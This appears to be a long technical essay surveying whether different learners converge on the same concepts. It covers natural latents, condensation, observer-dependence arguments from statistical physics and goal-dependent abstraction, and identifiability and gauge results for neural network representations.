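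One could reply that these agents disagree profoundly and that the usual measure fails to show it. Wentworth and Lorell consider changing the measure, but they also found a partial fix. If both agents build their latents by redrawing each part at random given the others, they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the strings. Wentworth and Lorell also proved a general bound for this method, though it gets worse as the number of parts grows and they call it "mediocre". According to the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, the 2025 theorem still requires exact agreement. A person and an AI system have learned from quite different data, so approximate agreement is the case that matters most.

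The same discussion raises a more basic difficulty. People often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine, probably including whether a friend is sincere. It is also not obvious how a concept carries over from one setting to another. The color of a red marker may be a natural latent over parts of the marker, and the color of a red car over parts of the car, but this does not explain why both are redness. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of settings is also natural over each of them. If such a latent exists for redness, one concept could cover both objects, but nobody has yet exhibited one.

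### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions and formally proved several of its informal results. They agreed that most possible abstractions are useless and that no sensible mind would learn them. They were less sure how much the remaining ones should overlap, and they thought the theory had several gaps.

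One gap concerned the choice of variables, since whether information is redundant across a system's parts depends on how we divide the system. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, because influences travel locally. It would make no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space. We can still describe each patch in different ways, but this doesn't change which information the patches share.

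The critics weren't convinced. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its center of mass and each particle's distance from that center, which is sensible but not local. A long chain of local changes, each overlapping the next, can also add up to a change that mixes everything. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve this dispute, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to split the world into X₁ and X₂, which is part of their coarse-graining scheme.

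Wentworth accepted most of the other criticisms. One was that the early theorems described infinite systems, while real abstractions occur in finite ones. He later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 paper is an advance here because its theorem holds for finite systems and gives explicit error bounds. Wentworth also agreed that the theory described what information an abstraction contains but not how a mind encodes it. The theory still doesn't explain this, which matters in practice because a researcher looking for a concept inside a network has to know what form it takes there.

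The critics also complained that almost two years into the project nobody had run a major experiment, even though Wentworth presented the hypothesis as largely empirical. He answered that he had done some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory rather than produce results he could defend to others. That is a reasonable way to do early research, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the hypothesis.

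Readers of the review raised further objections. One wanted more attention to learning, since a mind can only share abstractions that it can learn from limited data with limited computing power. Another asked about the number three. The reader had a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, and no single object indicates that there are three. If redundancy is the mark of a natural concept, then three, one of the most widely shared concepts, seems to lack it, at least when each object is treated as one part.

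### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has developed a second formal theory, called condensation, which handles many concepts at once. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks' only goal is to fetch as little text as possible, so they write shared information once, in a notebook with several tags.

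*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then cat or dog if the topic is animals, or hammer or saw if it is tools, with equal chances. We can store each word in full in its own two-bit notebook. Or we can store the topic in a one-bit notebook tagged with all three words, and keep one more bit for each word. The last column shows the case where the topic notebook lacks the tag for word 1, so word 1 needs a full notebook of its own.

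| Question | Bits needed | Words stored in full | Topic shared by all | Topic missing a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the shared topic notebook minimizes the reading needed for every question. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. He proved that any two perfect condensations of the same material correspond. For any group of words, the notebooks tagged with every word in the group together contain the same information in both systems. An approximate version of the result covers systems that are nearly perfect. A natural latent is a special case, with one shared notebook and a private one for each part.

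Perfect condensation has the same weakness as exact natural latents, because it requires that a notebook's contents can be worked out from any single item it is tagged with. Demski notes that some material has no good condensation, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they match. Each of the three carries one bit and no two share any information, but all three together contain only two bits, so the clerk who fetches three separate notebooks reads one bit too many. Demski also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed and that its system of tags is rather artificial.

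Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and is looking for common ground between minds rather than one correct way to describe the world. Demski thinks the mathematics doesn't reflect this, since it singles out a correct set of concepts. But it does so only after someone has chosen the questions, so two information desks with different lists of questions could both be perfect and still have different notebooks. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) suggests that agents could start by agreeing on something objective, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

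*Elementary condensation* also used the cost measure to compare ways of extracting concepts from the activations of small language models. These included a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The sparse autoencoder did better on the openings of children's stories. It also got 86 percent of the way to the ideal score on artificial data with known concepts. But when the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first, principal component analysis did clearly better. Its features divided the 50 words into broad groups, while the sparse autoencoder used each of its few features for a single word.

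These scores are not evidence for or against Eisenstat's theorem, because they rank methods without checking whether two good sets of concepts agree. *Elementary condensation* suggests testing this directly by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starts and comparing what they learn.

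## The view that concepts depend on the observer's choices

Condensation singles out a set of concepts only once someone has chosen the questions, and some critics of the convergence hypotheses think that descriptions in physics also depend on such choices. Margot Stakenborg argues this in her April 2026 essay, *An Ontology of Representations*. She argues that nothing in the motion of a gas's molecules, Wentworth's standard example, requires us to describe the gas by energy, volume and particle count. She accepts that today's models agree with one another, but attributes this to shared biases and to training data that people produced at a human scale with human instruments. She thinks a model trained only on quantum simulations might form concepts that don't match ours at all.

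### Entropy and the size of the cells

Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas as k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the number of microstates compatible with the gas's macrostate. The macrostate is what we can see from outside, such as the gas filling the left half of a box. A microstate is the position and momentum of every molecule. Positions and momenta vary continuously, so W is infinite unless we divide the possible states into a grid and count its cells. Stakenborg points out that the size of the cells is arbitrary, and concludes that different grids lead to different macrostates, and so to different candidates for the natural concepts.

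The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the possible states of one molecule fill a region of size Γ and each cell has size w. One molecule then has Γ/w cells to choose from, and N independent molecules have (Γ/w)^N arrangements, so

S = Nk ln Γ − Nk ln w.

Physicists also divide the count by a factor for swapping identical molecules, but an expansion doesn't change that factor. The cell size w appears only in the last term, which is constant as long as N is fixed. Making the cells ten times smaller adds Nk ln 10 to the entropy of every macrostate. If the gas expands to twice its volume at the same temperature, Γ doubles and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2, whatever w is. A mole of gas at 300 kelvin absorbs about 1,730 joules of heat if it expands this way slowly, and a calorimeter will measure the same heat whatever cell size the experimenter chose.

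The formula assumes that the cells fit neatly into the box. To see what happens when they don't, we can cut the box into an odd number of slices, start with the gas in the left half, and count every slice that the half touches:

| Slices | Entropy per molecule before (in units of k) | Entropy after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.405 |
| 11 | 1.79 | 2.40 | 0.606 |
| 101 | 3.93 | 4.62 | 0.683 |
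| 1,001 | 6.22 | 6.91 | 0.692 |

The entropies keep growing as the slices get thinner, but the rise from a half-full box to a full one settles at ln 2, or 0.693. A single cell as big as the box would show no rise, since both states would fall in the same cell. The cells therefore have to be small, but it doesn't matter how small. Quantum mechanics supplies a natural cell size, Planck's constant for each pair of position and momentum, which also fixes the additive constant in the entropy. Experimenters can check its value by measuring the heat a substance absorbs as it warms from near absolute zero.

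Stakenborg also notes that the entropy of the exact probability distribution never changes. Only the coarse-grained entropy grows, and she infers that this growth is an artifact of our level of description. The grid does affect the timing, because a finer grid resolves the details of the distribution for longer. But once the gas has spread out, every grid of small cells gives the same rise of Nk ln 2. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, ridicule the idea that entropy only measures someone's ignorance, since an ice cube would then melt when the observer knew little enough about it.

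In *Is the coarse-grained entropy of classical statistical mechanics an anthropomorphism?*, Grünbaum (1973) was already defending coarse-grained entropy against the charge that it is anthropomorphic. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) compares macroscopic properties to a microscope, which needs an eyepiece suited to the human eye but still shows something real.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* notes that Boltzmann's counting argument works only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes, and that we can't get rid of the grid by shrinking its cells to zero. It finds none of the proposed justifications entirely satisfactory. These problems are good reasons to think that nobody fully understands why coarse-graining works, but they aren't evidence that two competent physicists would end up with different variables for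 the same gas.

### Choices that do change the macroscopic variables

Suppose two gases sit side by side, with N molecules each, and we remove the wall between them. If the gases differ, each expands into twice its volume and the total entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2. If they are the same gas, the entropy doesn't rise. A physicist who can't tell two isotopes apart will calculate zero, and her predictions will be correct until someone produces a membrane that lets only one of them through. She then needs to add composition as a macroscopic variable, which changes the entropy increase she calculates from zero to 2Nk ln 2. The choice of variables therefore does much more than shift the entropy by a constant.

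Shalizi and Moore distinguish choices of variables that change the macrostates from those that don't. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume define the same macrostates as temperature and entropy, so switching between these pairs makes no difference. Other switches give a finer description. Thermodynamics uses totals for the whole system, whereas hydrodynamics uses the density of each small region, which is needed to study sound waves. Both theories work well, so neither set of variables can be the only objective one.

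Shalizi and Moore propose that the observer chooses what to measure, and the system's dynamics then determine the coarse-grained states. For example, someone who records only the current position of a swinging pendulum can't predict its later positions, because those also depend on which way it is moving. Two successive readings also give the velocity, and position and velocity together are enough. In general, measurement histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for future measurements. Shalizi and Moore show that these states are the coarsest ones that predict as well as the full history does, and that they are essentially unique.

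If this is right, once observers choose what to predict, the best summary for predicting it is fixed. Two language models that learn to predict the same text should need the same summary, while a model that predicts images may need a different one. The result applies to ideal predictors with as much memory as they need, so we can't infer from it what a learner with less memory would keep.

### Whether the scheme picks the fixed point

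Very different substances share the same critical exponents, and this universality looks like a good objection to Stakenborg's view. She replies that the renormalization group is itself a coarse-graining procedure, and that someone has to choose its blocking rule, cutoff and truncation. In her view, universality is robust to changes in the starting system but not to arbitrary changes in the coarse-graining procedure. She adds that the choice of procedure determines which fixed point the flow approaches, and therefore which couplings count as relevant.

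Proponents of this view are right that some coarse-graining rules fail, as decimation does on the critical square grid, and that relevance depends on the fixed point. Temperature is relevant at the critical point, but near K = 0 the one-dimensional rule K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K is roughly K′ = K², so a small coupling shrinks and is irrelevant there.

It is much more doubtful that the scheme determines which fixed point the flow reaches. A magnet's correlation length in nanometers is a property of the magnet, and blurring changes only how many grid spacings it covers. If that number is 1,000 in a magnet slightly above its critical temperature, ten steps with b = 2 reduce it to about one, and any sound blocking rule then leads to the disordered fixed point. At exactly the critical temperature, the correlation length is infinite and stays infinite however often we halve it. So the temperature, not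 the blocking rule, determines which of these two fixed points the flow reaches. The system's symmetry also helps determine the fixed point. With the same cutoff function, a three-dimensional magnet has ν near 0.63 if its spins can only point up or down, and near 0.71 if they can point in any direction.

Stakenborg could still ask who decides which rules are sound. If physicists threw out every rule that gave unwelcome exponents, the agreement among the rest would mean little. But they can check the exponents independently, because laboratories measure them and the conformal bootstrap calculates them without any blocks. It is hard to think of a comparable check for concepts. When two networks group the same photographs differently, we have no measurement to show whether one of them has failed as decimation does.

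Her argument from scale is more persuasive. She describes physics as a patchwork of theories, each suited to its own range of scales, with awkward transitions between them. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays bunch together, while wave optics predicts a pattern of fringes that has no counterpart in ray optics. A learner that observed only one range of scales could therefore lack concepts that another learner needed. But this doesn't show that two learners with the same observations would form different concepts.

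### Concepts that depend on goals

Learners might also form different concepts because they want different things. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a grid of six by six pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. Two players see the same grid and follow the same rules. Both must keep their programs short, so neither can list what to do for each pixel separately. They differ only in the picture that earns them points (# is black):

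```
Player A          Player B
# # # # # #       . . . . . .
# # # # # #       . # # # # .
# # # # # #       . # # # # .
. . . . . .       . # # # # .
. . . . . .       . # # # # .
. . . . . .       . . . . . .
```

Player A will presumably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and player B "rim" and "center". Knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim, or vice versa, because each half contains eight central pixels and ten rim pixels.

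The post makes similar points about sensors, surroundings and processing limits. A system with a black-and-white camera won't have a concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all. If the natural abstraction hypothesis requires learners to match in all these respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because every round starts from a random grid. No pixel carries information about any other, so the only natural latents are trivial, and all the structure comes from the scoring. A fairer test would use a world with structure of its own. One reader of the post added that if both players shared a board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

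A gas does have structure of its own, and in a dialogue with Wentworth published in 2024, Martín Soto imagined someone who cares only about the position of one particular molecule in a gas. Knowing the pressure barely helps locate that molecule, so Soto asked why this person would have a concept of pressure. Wentworth answered that nothing better is available. In air, a molecule travels roughly 200 times its own diameter between collisions, and each collision magnifies an error in its path by about that factor. After ten collisions, or about a nanosecond, the error has grown by a factor of about 10²³. Without impossibly precise measurements, only the usual macroscopic variables still help predict where the molecule will be. Wentworth allowed one exception. Someone who cares only about, say, the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position can't predict it at all, and so has no use for pressure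 or any other summary.

Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can detect, and possibly on the observer's goals. Wentworth agreed, but he doesn't think this matters much for capable agents, because they overcome their initial limits. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they built cameras that detect it. He also thinks that many agents discover their specific aims late, like a player who learns halfway through a game what counts as winning. Until then, they benefit from collecting concepts that are useful for many aims.

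This is a fairly good argument that capable agents can learn one another's concepts, but they may not use the same ones. As one reader of the dialogue objected, an agent with limited capacity learns only a small share of the concepts that might be useful, and its goals influence which. To understand someone else's concept, it may first have to learn a series of simpler ones. The reader also wondered whether anyone but a religious Jew would come up with the concept of a kosher animal on their own.

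### When different goals favor the same information

*Natural Abstraction* (2023) formulates the question mathematically. An agent faces one of many possible situations but has only a few internal states to record which one. It then chooses an action based only on its internal state. The agent's coarse-graining is how it sorts situations into internal states, and the post studies when agents with different goals prefer the same sorting.

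If any goal is allowed, learned concepts almost never converge. For every way of sorting situations into groups, we can invent a goal that makes it the best one, by giving the agent a point for naming the group a situation belongs to.

The exceptions come from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. Suppose one forecast covers both temperature (warm or cold) and rain (wet or dry), and another covers only rain. The fuller forecast is at least as good for everyone, because anyone who receives it can ignore the temperature. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses the term "garbling" for a source of information that we can produce by processing another, possibly with some randomness, so the rain forecast is a garbling of the fuller one. Blackwell's theorem states that one source of information is at least as good as another for every goal exactly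 when the other is a garbling of it.

A forecast can carry more information and still be less useful for a particular decision. A forecast that distinguishes "warm and wet", "warm and dry" and "cold" carries 1.5 bits, while "wet or dry" carries only one. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella will be right every day with the one-bit forecast, but only three days out of four with the 1.5-bit forecast. Two different ways of sorting situations into the same number of groups are never comparable in Blackwell's sense. Agents with arbitrary goals therefore agree on little more than that dividing the groups further never makes a sorting less useful.

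They can agree on more if their goals concern outcomes in a shared world. *Natural Abstraction* constructs an example that we can picture as a prize machine. The machine displays one of four colors and one of five numbers, and has ten different prizes. To win a particular prize, a player presses a button that matches either the color or the number. The color buttons fail 1 percent of the time. These are the chances of winning:

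| Internal states available | Player tracks the color | Player tracks the number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Players who want different prizes should all track the color if they have four internal states and the number if they have five. They agree because every prize requires the same buttons. Knowing the color doesn't help predict the number, so a player that gains a fifth state replaces its concept with an unrelated one. A player's concept here therefore depends on its memory and not on its goal.

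Wentworth partly answers the capacity problem by arguing that an agent can use a concept without storing everything it stands for. For example, we can reason about what the trees of a species have in common without memorizing their DNA sequence. Wentworth finds this intuitively convincing, but the post has no model of how it would work.

In another version of the machine, there are ten numbers, and a number button works only when the color also matches and the number is the one that belongs to the prize. With four internal states, all players track the color and win 99 percent of the time. With five, they disagree, because each wants to single out a situation in which its own prize is certain. This disagreement matters very little, because even perfect information would raise a player's chance of winning only to 99.1 percent. If using more memory carries any real penalty, all players will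 stop at four states.

The post also proves a result about typical goals. If one way of sorting lets an agent bring about everything that another does, possibly with some outcomes swapped, then it is at least as good on average across goals, provided the average doesn't favor some outcomes over others. This result is connected to Alexander Turner's theorems on power-seeking, according to which agents with many different goals tend to prefer having more options. Information that gives an agent more control over outcomes is attractive for the same reason.

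*Natural Abstraction* acknowledges that the model ignores how much computation agents need and treats the world as a list of situations with no notion of distance. Wentworth's argument depends on which information survives at a distance, so the model can't test it. The model shows that a shared world can make agents with different goals keep the same information, but not how often real environments do so.

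### What an unnatural concept costs

In a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth wrote that a capable system could do without natural abstractions, but might then need enormous amounts of data or exponentially more computation, for example to simulate everything at the quantum level. A system can also use a concept that doesn't fit the world and make bad predictions. He thinks reasoning that is both efficient and correct relies on natural abstractions, so nearly all highly capable systems will use them.

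This is hard to dispute for a gas, where a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules with six coordinates each and the alternative is a handful of macroscopic numbers. But this compares a natural summary with no summary. For concepts to depend on the observer, there only has to be a rival summary of similar simplicity, as there is in the pixel game. On a grid of a million pixels, listing an instruction for each pixel would take a million entries, while "top half" and "rim" would each take about a line of code. The rim may need four comparisons where the top half needs one, but that is far from an exponential difference, and player B has no use for the top half however simple it is.

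The answer also depends on the measure. The two pairs of concepts come out equal when measured by counting internal states, but economists have other measures. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) constructs a family of cost functions for information, including mutual information, which is usually measured in bits. All of them respect Blackwell's order, so they never assign a garbling a higher cost than the original. But when Blackwell's order does not rank two sources, different functions in the family can presumably disagree about which has the higher cost, and the disputed concepts are mostly of this kind. These functions also measure the cost of information, whereas Wentworth is talking about computation and data.

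Researchers could measure this more directly by forcing some models to use a given set of concepts across a wide range of tasks, leaving others free, and recording how much more data, computation or memory the constrained models need to perform equally well. Wentworth predicts that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set, so models using one of a few good sets of concepts should need clearly fewer resources than models using any other. If models using many quite different sets needed nearly the same resources, his prediction would be wrong, even if no capable system ever simulated the world at the quantum level.

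Someone would still have to choose the tasks, so the result would still depend on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a conversation in which Alex Altair suggested measuring the differences between goals as well. On this version of the hypothesis, a small change in a system's goals would change its concepts only slightly, and only an exponentially large change in goals would change them a lot. The post favors the idea but reports finding no work that tried it.

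Which concepts a learner forms may also depend on its design. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but look alike because both animals had to swim fast. Squid live in the same water but look very different, partly because they have no backbone. In the post's example from image recognition, ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can change the label to "toaster". Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. Fooling these classifiers took changes that make sense to people, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur.

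So the ordinary classifiers had apparently learned a concept of "apple" that used few resources and was accurate on normal photographs, but wasn't the human one. One reader of the post replied that convergence is interesting only if it follows from the pressures to predict well and use few resources, which nearly every learner faces. If a network needs an additional requirement about resolution to see apples as people do, the human concept doesn't meet that standard.

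## The view that only invariant structure converges

The third view holds that only part of a representation should converge, whereas the first two treat it as a whole that either converges or doesn't. Two models should agree on the properties that stay the same under every permitted change of representation, but they may differ in everything else. Two physicists using different coarse-graining schemes likewise agree on a critical exponent but differ on the location of a fixed point. This view yields predictions only once we specify which changes are permitted.

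### The gauge of a representation

Suppose a network turns an input into a vector h, then multiplies h by a readout matrix W to get its outputs. If we replace h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, where V is any invertible matrix, the outputs don't change, because WV⁻¹Vh = Wh. We call the choice of V the representation's gauge.

Here are three inputs in two dimensions, with a readout that adds the coordinates. V stretches the first coordinate by a factor of four.

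| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input a | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Input b | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Input c | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Readout | (1, 1) | (¼, 1) |
| Outputs for a, b, c | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Distance from a to b | 1 | 4 |
| Distance from a to c | 2 | 2 |
| Nearest neighbor of a | b | c |

No test of the outputs could distinguish the two versions, but the nearest neighbor of *a* has changed. Researchers often compare models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how well two full tables of similarities match on a scale from 0 to 1. The CKA between these two versions is only 0.64, although one is a rewriting of the other.

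Fewer quantities remain invariant as we allow more kinds of V. Whatever a linear readout can recover from h survives every invertible V, because we can adjust the readout to compensate. The number of dimensions that the vectors span also survives, as does a statement like "the step from a to b equals the step from c to d." Distances and angles generally don't survive, but a rotation preserves both, along with all the neighbors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts the common measurements in this way. It adds a middle case, a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale, which preserves angles, neighbors and CKA but not absolute distances.

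We can't permit as few changes as we like, because the network's design already means that some changes have no effect on its output. In a language model's attention mechanism, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets a query vector and a key vector, and in the standard design only the inner products of queries with keys affect the output. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves the output unchanged. It can change the angle between two keys, however, so that angle is not a property of what the model computes. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to the angles between them, can therefore discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

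One could object that training produces a particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to generalize from that geometry has to show it is stable across training runs.

### What equal predictions guarantee

For a large class of models, the gauge is the only freedom left in the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, building on earlier work in statistics. Their theorem covers models that give each label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the label. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, with the next token as the label.

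Suppose two such models always assign the same probabilities. For any two labels, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

[g(y₁) − g(y₂)] · f(x),

so this number is the same in both models. If the vectors have M coordinates, we can write down M such equations for M pairs of labels. As long as the difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, we can solve the equations and get f′(x) = A f(x), with one invertible matrix A for every input. This requires at least M + 1 labels. A language model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand coordinates has plenty, while a classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates has far too few.

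Two real models never make exactly the same predictions, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines models whose predictions are nearly equal. Predictions that are nearly equal by the usual measure of the difference between two distributions guarantee nothing about the representations. For example, suppose a token has a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a trillion in the other. This changes the usual measure by less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, but it changes the logarithm in the proof by 6.9. A different measure restores an approximate guarantee.

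Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to inner layers. They assume that repeated training always leads to the same outputs and that the later layers stretch or compress distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. An inner layer is then the same in every run up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This requires very low distortion, since even 1 percent makes the square root 0.14. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice. Where it holds, one can often remove the remaining rotation with independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. Only the order and signs of the coordinates then remain arbitrary.

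They also distinguish whether repeated training gives the same representation from whether that representation matches the hidden causes of the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes the same distinction and notes that the theorem of Roeder and colleagues concerns only agreement between learned representations. Two learners trained on captions by the writer who used "coast" for both beach and waves will agree perfectly, but neither will distinguish the beach from the waves.

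*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives a newer theorem connecting models that learn from different kinds of data. It concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give related inputs similar vectors. A second part of the training goal stops all the vectors from collapsing to one point. In the main case, it does this by requiring equal variance in every direction, which also rules out stretches. Suppose one JEPA learns from photographs and another from captions, and both learn from pairs that connect the same states of the world. If the best solution is unique up to a rotation, their vectors agree up to a rotation.

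Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to Balestriero and LeCun's summary of the condition on pairs as "two observations of one scene". In Balestriero and LeCun's basic model, every observation reveals the state completely, so two observations of one scene connect a state only to itself. The data then don't indicate that beach is closer to waves than to snow, and almost any assignment of vectors with the right variance is a perfect solution. With 60 states and 8 coordinates, the perfect solutions form a 436-dimensional space, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions.

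Li's objection is correct for that reading of the condition, but the formal theorem also allows pairs that connect different states. With such pairs, the theorem works for the same reason as Huh and colleagues' co-occurrence argument, which is that both networks learn from the same record of which states are paired.

### How training chooses the gauge

Training always ends with one particular set of weights, so something must select V. Dai Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, work out what selects it in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. For the best reconstruction, the network must keep the subspace in which the data vary most, but every choice of V reconstructs equally well.

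With a single input coordinate and a single hidden one, E and W are just numbers e and w. A perfect reconstruction needs ew = 1, so e = 4 and w = ¼ are as good as e = w = 1. If training proceeds in very small steps, each step changes e² and w² by the same amount, so the difference c = e² − w² keeps its initial value throughout. At the end,

e² = [c + √(c² + 4)] / 2.

A start at c = 0 leads to e = 1, and a start at c = 15.9 leads to e = 4. A network whose two coordinates started at these values would end up with the stretch in the example above. The formula does not include the data, so collecting more data doesn't change this.

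Their Theorem 2 generalizes this to many coordinates. Two runs from independent random starts almost certainly end with a CKA below 1, however many training samples they have. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, every run ends with the same gauge, up to a rotation. In the small example, the penalty is proportional to e² + w², which is smallest for a given product ew when e and w are equal. Forcing W to be the transpose of E has the same effect, and starting from very small weights nearly does.

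Simulations of this network confirmed the main predictions. Without a penalty, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size agreed on distances or neighbors within the chosen tolerance. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably at 4,096 samples or more. At these sample sizes, the runs also agreed on the subspace under every training procedure.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for deep linear networks. Most of the best solutions do not match one another, and trained networks agree only because of a side effect of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. In both cases, many representations fit the data equally well, and the training method selects ones with matching distances. Two networks with the same distances may therefore be like two groups of physicists whose numbers agree because both use the MS-bar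 convention. Their agreement is not evidence that the convention is a fact about nature.

Neighbors are somewhat more stable than distances. In the example, the squared distances from a to b and c are 1 and 4. Stretching the first coordinate by 1.5 changes their ratio by a factor of at most 2.25, which is less than 4, so b remains a's nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, but it rarely helps in practice because an input's tenth and eleventh neighbors typically differ in squared distance by only a few percent.

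### When two training goals agree on order

Changing the training goal can change the best solution, even when each goal has only one. Theorem 3 of Shi and colleagues compares two contrastive goals in an idealized world. Both depend on the ratio of how often two events occur together to how often they would by chance. Under InfoNCE, the inner products of the learned representations match the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant and a change of scale. Under the spectral contrastive loss, they match the ratio itself.

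We can see the effect in the world of beach, waves, snow and skiers, where beach has a ratio of 1.92 with itself, 1.28 with waves and 0.40 with snow:

| | Logarithm of the ratio | Ratio itself |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, beach to waves | 0.81 | 1.28 |
| Squared distance, beach to snow | 3.14 | 3.04 |
| Second divided by first | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Both learners put waves closer to beach than snow, but by different amounts. The logarithm is increasing, so it keeps the order of the ratios. Shi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two learners order all distances the same way once they have enough data. Each concept then has the same neighbors in both learners, but the CKA between the learners remains below 1.

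Learners can need a lot of data before they agree on the order of the distances between inputs. Shi and colleagues checked this order for eight of the 256 inputs in a simulated world. None of the 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly with 270 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. The relative sizes of the distances did not agree within the tolerance at any sample size.

### Where trained networks depart from the theorems

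Shi and colleagues also recorded predictions for real networks before training them on small synthetic images. The networks do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and several of the predictions failed.

The clearest failure involved the two contrastive goals. At 500,000 training images, all 64 pairs of networks with different goals disagreed about neighbors by more than the tolerance. On average they shared 31 percent of an image's ten nearest neighbors, compared with 72 and 64 percent for pairs with the same goal. If the goals had changed only the sizes of the distances, an increasing function could have converted one network's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues had predicted that such a function would remove at least half of the mismatch left after a linear fit, but it removed 15 percent. So the goal affected which images a network treated as similar, not only how similar.

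Other predictions failed in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues expected networks trained without weight decay to disagree about neighbors from run to run, but at 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. That prediction went beyond Theorem 2, which deals with CKA. With small starting weights, distances agreed less reliably than predicted. The prediction about weight decay was more accurate, and all 96 pairs trained with weight decay on 250,000 images agreed on relative distances.

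The theorems show which differences a training goal permits, and the experiments show which of these arise. The result on contrastive goals is more troubling for the third view, because the order of distances changed with the training goal in these networks, although it had seemed a good candidate for an invariant.

### Shared attributes and shared relations

The invariant might be simpler than an order of distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy suggest in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that models share a list of which attributes each object has. In their account, a model represents each object as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute the object has, plus some noise. The vectors and weights differ from model to model.

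Suppose every object has four attributes, the attribute vectors are perpendicular, the weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and each object's total vector has length one. Without noise, the inner product of two objects then depends only on the attributes they share:

| Attributes in common | Possible inner products |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.61 to 0.84 |

Every model of this kind puts a pair that shares three attributes closer together than a pair that shares one. With some weights, a pair that shares two attributes can be closer together than a pair that shares three, so two models can have the same broad similarities but different finer orderings.

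Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract something like these lists. The extracted features often matched better across models than the original activations did. Two language models' representations also matched better for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if rare words have noisier vectors. Both findings fit the account, but the first depends on the extraction tool, and if the extracted features were invariant, they would ideally show the improvement more consistently.

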